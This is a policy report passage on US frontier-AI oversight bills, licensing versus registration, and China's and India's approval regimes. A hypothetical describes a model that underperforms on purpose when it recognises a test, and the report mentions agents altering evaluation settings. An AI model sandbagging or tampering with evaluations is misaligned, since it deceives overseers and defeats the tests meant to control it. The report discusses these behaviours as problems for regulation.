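The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require the Energy Department to start, within 90 days of enactment, evaluating models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and some of the tests would be classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department would assess the chance of dangers including loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior".

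Accounts of the bill differ on whether a developer must pass these tests or only take them. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on putting a system on the market until it meets safety criteria, which would be preclearance. ObjectSecurity, a security company, describes a ban on deployment unless the developer complies with the program's obligations, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day. On that account, a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on the tests.

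The second account fits the bill's stated purpose better. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) presents the program as a way to give Congress evidence for future oversight. Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a detailed plan, which could include licensing. According to MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, even nationalization is an option for preventing or managing superintelligence. The tests could therefore be the first stage of a license.

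A deadline for the testers can weaken a mandatory test. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block the release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concluded that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to finish its evaluations on time. But a deadline also protects developers from a slow agency. Letting the agency extend it once, if it gives its reasons in writing, would be a fair compromise.

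### Orders to correct a fault

A correction order requires a developer to fix a particular fault but not to shut down its model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act comes close, but most of its duties concern reporting. After an IVO recommends a correction, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the response is enough. The developer must send the Under Secretary this opinion and a summary of the findings within 30 days of receiving the original report.

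A developer could meet the first deadline by answering that it planned no changes. Failing to answer could cost the developer up to $1 million a day, but the bill doesn't clearly let anyone order it to follow the advice. The Under Secretary could demand another assessment. The Attorney General could sue if the fault also broke the minimum rules for safety frameworks. Otherwise officials would need the emergency power, which is meant for far worse dangers.

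Trahan's November revisions would fill this gap by adding correction orders. She released a summary of the updated bill on November 19 and promised to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The revisions would also keep stronger state laws. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the July version would have overridden state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, including those in California and New York.

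### Stopping a model in an emergency

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's law. A risk can be present today even if the harm is years away, so "imminent" may restrict the Secretary less than it appears to.

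The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, based only on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days after that to hold it and decide. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding stating its factual basis, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on new evidence.

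These rules address many of the complaints about the export controls on Anthropic, but they limit court review of provisional orders. A company could challenge a final order in court, but it could bring only constitutional claims against a provisional one. The company would get the preliminary reasons and Congress a copy of the order within three days, but a provisional order that lasted only 18 days, as those controls did, could end before a judge examined the evidence. The company could ask for a hearing, but the Secretary could choose the hearing officer.

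The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though it might still try to use them for another stated reason, such as the risk that a foreign military would obtain the model.

A suspension order would cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs, so the developer couldn't evade the order by distilling the model. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them, so an independent rival that had distilled the model could keep selling its own version. Violations could cost $10 million a day, more than twice the average daily revenue of a company that barely qualifies as very large, and willful violators could face ten years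 in prison.

The SAFE AI Act would give officials "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, also want safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would let states adopt stronger rules. They released only an outline on November 19, and Representative Don Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the text.

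The AI Kill Switch Act would give the emergency power to the Department of Homeland Security, which would consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Developers would have to report incidents and build the technical means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, as Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported. Requiring those technical means is a useful addition to any emergency power, because a company can't obey a shutdown order without a reliable way to shut the model down.

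The Senate draft reported in September could come closest to a license. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to try to prevent catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, citing Reuters, wrote that negotiators still disagreed about how much power officials should have and who should run the tests. The power would resemble an emergency stop if a developer could release its model unless officials objected, but it would be preclearance if the developer had to wait for an answer.

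### One finding under three bills

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the licensing example, is now very large. On March 1, 2029, while measuring how well a new model can hack, its testers discover that the model does badly on purpose whenever it recognizes a test. Larkfield hasn't released the model, but its staff already use it for research.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses California's definition of when a model's deception is a critical safety incident, which excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Larkfield's test was about hacking, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. The company would have to report the incident within 72 hours if the deception undermined its monitoring and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but its lawyers might dispute both points.

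The auditor's duties don't depend on that definition. If the IVO concludes on March 5 that its last favorable report is no longer valid, it must tell the Under Secretary and Larkfield by March 12. Larkfield must answer by March 19, and the IVO must judge the answer by March 26. If the IVO also finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary by March 8. The Secretary could suspend internal use that day, but Larkfield's staff could keep using the model unless the Secretary did so.

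Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Energy Department would test for this behavior, and Larkfield would have to submit the model before release. Larkfield could release the model even if the department confirmed the deception, unless the Act also required it to pass the tests. Either way, the restriction applies to putting a system on the market, so research inside Larkfield could probably continue. The model might also fool the department's testers, who would need Larkfield's evidence to know what to look for.

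The AI Kill Switch Act would require Larkfield to report the deception if it counted as an incident. Homeland Security could then order Larkfield to slow or suspend the model if the model could cause catastrophic harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents changed evaluation settings on the company's own computers, so Larkfield would need a shutdown control that its model couldn't reach. If Homeland Security didn't act, Larkfield could decide whether to use that control.

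The FRONTIER Act handles this finding best, because the auditor has to act even if the company and the officials would rather wait. Its weakness is that only the Secretary can stop the model. The Risk Evaluation Act might hold back a release without an emergency finding, but it would do little about a model that Larkfield kept for itself.

### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals has become law. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no later action as of September. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's six sponsors, pressed in September for a committee vote and for new language on containing models. The Kill Switch Act also dates from July, and the SAFE AI Act is still an outline. In the Senate,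 Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz canceled a session on AI legislation before the August recess, and the negotiators had published no text by mid-September.

The introduced bills, like the Sanders and Casar bill, will lapse in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune, two of the three Senate negotiators, will lose control of the schedule.

The change probably helps Trahan's revised bill and the SAFE AI Act, which leave stronger state laws in place. A major objection to the FRONTIER Act's predecessor, a June draft, was that it would have overridden state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and other groups asked Congress for a federal minimum that states could exceed, binding government standards, and mandatory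 independent audits.

President Trump wants to override those laws and could veto such a bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to overcome a veto. Emergency powers and outside audits already have sponsors from both parties, so they have a better chance than a rule requiring approval before every frontier release.

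## The argument between licensing and registration

Most of the bills in Congress would let a developer go ahead until somebody objects. Supporters of licensing think developers should need approval first, because officials can do little about a dangerous model once it has been released. Supporters of registration think a government should find out who is building what before it claims the power to refuse permission.

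### The case for a register

Sam Altman asked Congress for licensing in May 2023. In July, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed a milder measure, a national registry, in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. They pointed out that policymakers knew only what the companies had chosen to disclose, and that even the companies could only guess what their competitors had.

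The proposed register would cover models with capabilities near or slightly above GPT-4's. Developers would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the weights or data files. It would be illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. A bank buying an AI service would therefore want proof of registration, so customers would do much of the enforcement.

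The plan's main attraction is that it sets no safety standard. Officials could start the register without first agreeing on what makes a model safe, and its staff would gain expertise for later rules. Existing laws ban many of the worst uses of AI, and the people who enforce them could use the register to find out whom to question. *AI Model Registries*, by McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, sets out a longer version of the plan, in which developers would file both commercial and safety information before public deployment.

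A register also makes other rules work better. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) are skeptical of most AI regulation, but they note that incident reports are much more useful if officials can tell which ones concern the same system. If three hospitals report the same fault in three products, a register may be the only way to find out that all three use the same model. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. Developers could even register safety tests before running them, as drug companies do with clinical trials, which would make bad results harder to hide.

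Hadfield and colleagues would let officials remove a developer from the register for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. Since using an unregistered model would be illegal, this makes their plan a revocable registration. But because the penalty is for hiding the facts, a developer that accurately described a dangerous model could stay on the register and sell it.

### Why visibility may come too late

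Suppose a developer files an accurate entry on Monday, stating that its new model gives expert help with growing viruses, and publishes the weights on Tuesday. The register has worked as intended, because officials know who built the model and what it can do, but they can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

A license would make the developer wait while officials studied its filing, which matters most when even the developer is unsure what its model can do. Third Way, a center-left think tank that wants mandatory vetting, similarly objects that developers can withdraw from voluntary testing at any time.

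The fairest comparison is between a license and a register combined with a power to stop a model later, as in the FRONTIER Act. A veto before release is then worth having if:

p × d × s × H > D + (1 − p) × f × R

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model is dangerous | 1% |
| d | Chance that a review detects the danger | 50% |
| s | Share of the harm done before a later order would take effect | 60% |
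| H | Total harm from a dangerous model | $100 billion |
| D | Cost of delaying the release | $150 million |
| f | Chance that officials wrongly refuse a safe model | 5% |
| R | Cost of a wrongful refusal | $2 billion |

The left side is the harm a veto is expected to prevent, counting only the share s that a later order would not prevent. The right side includes the cost of delay for every model and the risk of wrongly refusing a safe one. The $150 million could represent a 30-day wait that costs the developer and its customers $5 million a day.

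With these values, the veto prevents $300 million of expected harm and costs $249 million, so it is barely worth having. The values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for frontier AI. They are more useful for showing how easily the answer changes.

| Change | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 million | $249 million |
| Review detects only 25% of dangerous models | $150 million | $249 million |
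| Developer publishes the weights (s = 100%) | $500 million | $249 million |
| Developer keeps the weights and can shut the model down quickly (s = 30%) | $150 million | $249 million |
| Stricter officials (d = 70%, f = 15%) | $420 million | $447 million |

Halving the detection rate reverses the result. Making officials stricter also reverses it if they catch more dangerous models but refuse three times as many safe ones. Publishing a model's weights strengthens the case for a veto, because a later order then prevents almost nothing. In that case, the veto does more good than harm even if the review catches only one dangerous model in four. The same officials could therefore be justified in requiring a company to get permission before publishing weights, but not before offering a model through its own servers.

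Much of the disagreement about licensing is about p and H. If the harm H were $1 trillion, a probability p of one in a thousand would give the same $300 million as in the first row. There is no good data on either, so careful people can put different estimates into the formula and reach opposite conclusions.

The formula also omits three effects. Competitors may release an equally dangerous model soon after a refusal. A correct refusal also gives up any good the dangerous model would have done. But a developer that expects a review may test more carefully beforehand, which lowers p without extra work for the reviewers.

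### Could officials tell which models are dangerous?

Guha and colleagues doubt that regulators would be good at detection. American agencies are short of people who understand AI, and a general-purpose model has no single task to test it on. Car regulators, by contrast, can design a useful crash test because they know how cars crash. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, adds in its summary of their article that setting up an agency and its criteria would take months, if not years.

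The FDA's record is more encouraging. It authorized its first AI medical device in 1995 and had authorized 950 by August 2024, so a government agency can learn to review AI. But each of those devices does a known job, such as reading a scan, and the FDA can compare the device's answers with a doctor's. A frontier model has far more uses than any agency could check.

Third Way says that CAISI, the government's testing unit, has a budget of $15 million, which Third Way considers too little for systematic testing. With the illustrative values above, each extra percentage point of detection is worth $6 million per model, or $102 million a year for the 17 new models above 10^26 operations that Kumar and Manning forecast for 2026. That is nearly seven times CAISI's budget. If a larger budget can improve detection at all, a government that thinks the danger is this large is spending too little on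 testing, whether or not it adopts licensing.

Registration also requires expertise. Guha and colleagues note that officials may have to audit a developer in depth to check its filings. But a less expert office can still keep a useful register, whereas licensing depends on the quality of each decision.

### Delay and updates

Drug approval shows how long a review can take and how hard it is to shorten safely. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review time was 2.8 years from 1986 to 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to 10.1 months for standard applications, but researchers found that some of the time saved may have come from accepting less evidence. In the formula, a lower D can therefore come with a lower d.

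A license has to allow for routine updates, because delay does the most damage when it holds up a repair. The FDA has been exploring plans that let a medical device company describe certain changes in advance and then make them without applying again. This could work for an AI developer's routine security fixes, but it would be much less suitable for a new round of reinforcement learning, because the developer may not know in advance what the model will learn.

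### Do licenses protect the leading companies?

Evidence from other licensed industries partly supports this worry. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.1 billion to bring a new drug to market, though not all of that comes from regulation, since most of the research would be necessary anyway. They also cite a study in which new high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established companies. A 2015 White House report found that occupational licensing reduces employment, and another study linked physician lobbying to a higher probability that a state would license health care occupations.

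Licensing sometimes works as intended. Studies of previously unregulated health care occupations found that the quality of service improved after licensing began. Some other research suggests that making an existing license stricter brings diminishing returns. This pattern would favor a basic license over an elaborate one.

The objection that licensing protects the leading companies is fairly weak at a threshold of 10^26 operations, because a company that can spend $140 million on chip time can probably afford a $10 million application. The objection becomes much stronger if officials lower the threshold to keep up with cheaper training methods. Magic's larger run cost about $4 million, so a $10 million application would cost more than twice as much as the training.

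Critics also question the motives of companies that ask for regulation. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner accuses Anthropic of seeking a "protective moat" of federal rules and trade restrictions. A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is good. The risk of self-interest is still a reason to keep the leading developers from writing the tests that their competitors must pass.

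### Open-weight developers

A cautious official is more likely to refuse a license to a company that publishes its model's weights than to one that keeps control of its model. Guha and colleagues think such refusals could make the public less safe. Outside researchers have learned much of what they know about large models by studying open ones, and in computer security, openness has helped people find and fix faults. Even registration could slow this work if it burdened academics and volunteers. Hugging Face alone hosted more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote.

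A high threshold exempts nearly all open models. The conflict arises only for the few near the frontier, where the formula gives the strongest case for a veto. Developers could give outside researchers supervised access to models that officials won't let them publish. That would preserve some of the research, but the developer or the government would decide who can look for faults.

### Political favoritism

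Loesel (2026), an analyst at the free-market James Madison Institute, states this objection clearly in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*. Loesel argues that a government that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions. An official might first ask for safeguards against cyberattacks, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep CAISI's testing voluntary and have developers share their most advanced models a few weeks before release.

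The article appeared in May 2026, a month before the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's models off the market without a licensing statute. Third Way draws the opposite lesson from that episode, criticizing "relationship-based policy determinations" and calling for a mandatory process to replace them. A statute that required published standards, written reasons and access to a court would make favoritism harder to hide, though officials could still delay applications from companies they disliked.

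### Developers moving abroad

Guha and colleagues warn that a burdensome license could encourage foreign companies to build models outside its reach, and that officials would struggle to keep those models out. A country can partly address this by applying the license to anyone who offers a model there. The EU's AI Act applies in this way, so a company that wants European customers can't avoid the rules by moving its headquarters. But a country can't easily stop its residents from downloading weights published abroad.

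A company may find it easier to move a launch abroad than its researchers. Bit Wise's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* suggests that some Chinese companies may release products overseas first while they wait for approval at home. For a country worried about its own consumers, this is a tolerable drawback. But if the country is worried about a biological weapon, moving the launch abroad does little to reduce the danger.

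### How a register can fail

Many organizations fail to report to registers as required. American law requires sponsors of clinical trials to put their results in a federal database, and late reports can lead to penalties of thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled trials broke the reporting rules. Officials had avoided punishing anyone. A frontier register would have far fewer entries to check, so it would be obvious if a leading developer's entry were missing. A late or uninformative entry would be easier to overlook, and penalties would again depend on officials being willing to impose them.

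A register can also make people feel safer than they are. Guha and colleagues give the example of US Customs and Border Protection, which at first left a heavily used facial-recognition system out of its published inventory of AI uses. Anyone who trusted that inventory would have been misled about the agency's most sensitive technology. Even a complete AI register could mislead customers, who may see a registration number and assume that an official has tested the model. Each certificate should therefore state plainly that no official has tested it.

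The opposite failure is a register that turns into a license, which can happen without any deception. The US Environmental Protection Agency "registers" pesticides, but only after weighing a product's costs and benefits. The change is more troubling when officials make it without new authority, as happened in China.

### China's filing system

China began its algorithm register in March 2022. A company whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion had to file a few details and a self-assessment within ten working days after starting its service, so officials could hardly have meant the filing as advance permission. According to Matt Sheehan's study for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), China has long used such registers for things as varied as books and the color of cars, and intends them only as records.

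The generative AI rules of July 2023 kept the same filing duty, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) began withholding acceptance of a filing until it was satisfied with the model. Sheehan therefore describes the process as more like licensing. Another scholar, Angela Huyue Zhang, cited lawyers who had observed that many companies now only had to register.

Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer who interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024, found that two systems operated side by side, which may explain the disagreement. The original algorithm filing was mostly a formality. For a chatbot or other public generative service, the CAC could then require a separate model filing. The company submitted its internal tests and a list of blocked keywords, among other documents, and created accounts for officials to try the model before launch. If officials disliked the answers, the company adjusted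 the model and tried again. One lawyer said that it wasn't really possible to fail, but a company could keep repeating this process for a long time. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

In this report's terms, the model filing is preclearance, and it didn't stop the industry from growing. The CAC had accepted 190 models by August 2024, 796 services by the end of February 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, and 988 by the end of June according to AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*. Another 598 applications had completed a simpler registration because they used a model that had already passed. Early applicants complained of unclear demands, and ChinaTalk's *How Tight AI Regs Hurt Chinese Firms* cited a news report that the process could take two to three months. In February 2026, officials in Beijing said they had cut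 the average time there to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months*.

A service can wait much longer than the average. On July 15, 2026, the CAC published a list of seven phone AI services that had completed the filing process, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI. Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026) called this regulatory approval. ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu* reported that Apple's AI tools had been missing from Chinese iPhones for nearly two years, though Apple also needed technology from Chinese partners before it could launch. In March, a software fault briefly switched the service on for some Chinese users, and Apple confirmed that it was still awaiting approval (Ma, 2026, *Apple fixes glitch that enabled Apple Intelligence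 access in China*). The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval* reported that a Shanghai lawyer thought even this accident exposed Apple to penalties.

China's experience is strong evidence that regulators can turn registration into a veto without a change in the text of the law. The Cyberspace Administration of China needed only the freedom to decide when a filing was acceptable. Congress denied the FDA that freedom by barring it from reviewing food factories' registrations. A law creating an AI register could include the same bar and make each entry take effect automatically after a few days. American companies could ask a court to enforce these limits.

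China's filings are much weaker evidence about whether a veto prevents disasters. Bit Wise's interviewees all agreed that officials cared most about content. A draft standard from October 2023 would have required acceptable answers to more than 90% of prompts on sensitive subjects, including politics and ideology. An official can check this with a list of questions. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a weapon is much harder, and success at political censorship doesn't show that officials could do it.

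### India's two-week permission rule

The Indian government tried to introduce a permission requirement all at once. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI, according to a Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper on India. On March 1, 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued an advisory, effective immediately, telling platforms to get its "explicit permission" before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users.

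The timing looked political. National elections were approaching, and Google's Gemini had just answered a journalist's question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi, according to the Internet Governance Project (2024). A government that demands approval of AI models after one of them discusses its leader is a good example of what Loesel fears.

The advisory was also badly prepared. Companies had no definition of "untested", and experts warned that the rule would stifle start-ups, as the privacy association IAPP reported. The government then said that the permission requirement would not apply to start-ups, according to iTnews Asia's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with one that dropped the requirement but still made platforms label unreliable models and prevent unlawful content. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory,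 Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumes that the ministry dropped the requirement because of industry concerns.

Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, sees the withdrawal as a sign of the government's agility. Withdrawing the advisory was certainly better than defending a bad rule, but two weeks of confusion is a lot to go through to learn that a permission rule needs definitions. The advisory ended too soon to show how well officials would have judged the models, but it does show that a rule announced without a standard or procedure can lose support before anyone tests it.

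### Starting with a register

Several proposals try to avoid both problems by adding powers in stages. Hadfield and colleagues call registration an "important foundational step" toward licensing, if policymakers later see a need for it. Guha and colleagues would begin with reports of harmful incidents and audits by independent firms, and they oppose a single new agency for all of AI. If a government wants licenses, they suggest first testing new products in a "regulatory sandbox", an officially supervised trial where both sides learn what the rules should require.

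The cost formula also favors beginning with a register, because a register can help officials choose which models to review. Suppose that 20 new models appear in a year. Four have a 1% chance of being dangerous and the other 16 have a 0.1% chance, with the other values as before. Reviewing all 20 would cost about $5 billion and prevent $1.7 billion of expected harm. Reviewing only the four riskier models would cost $1 billion and prevent $1.2 billion. Licensing would therefore be worth its cost if limited to those four, but not if applied to all 20. The register would need to include test results and details of the training method, because officials could not identify the four from a name and a compute total alone.

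A legislature that holds licensing in reserve must decide when to use it. If it waits for a disaster before writing the law, licensing will come too late to prevent that harm, and legislators will be writing in a panic. It could instead pass the licensing procedure in advance, including the grounds for refusal, the deadlines and the right to a hearing, and keep it inactive until a stated event. The event might be a finding by independent testers that a model gives novices substantial help with a biological weapon. To prevent the drift that occurred in China, the power could cover only models with that ability and expire after a year unless the legislature renewed it.

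Such a trigger can fail if testers miss the ability, or if a government presses them to report it when it isn't there. The reserve power would also be useless without trained reviewers, so the register's office would have to hire and train them while it still had no authority to refuse anything. A legislature looking for savings might well cut those jobs first.
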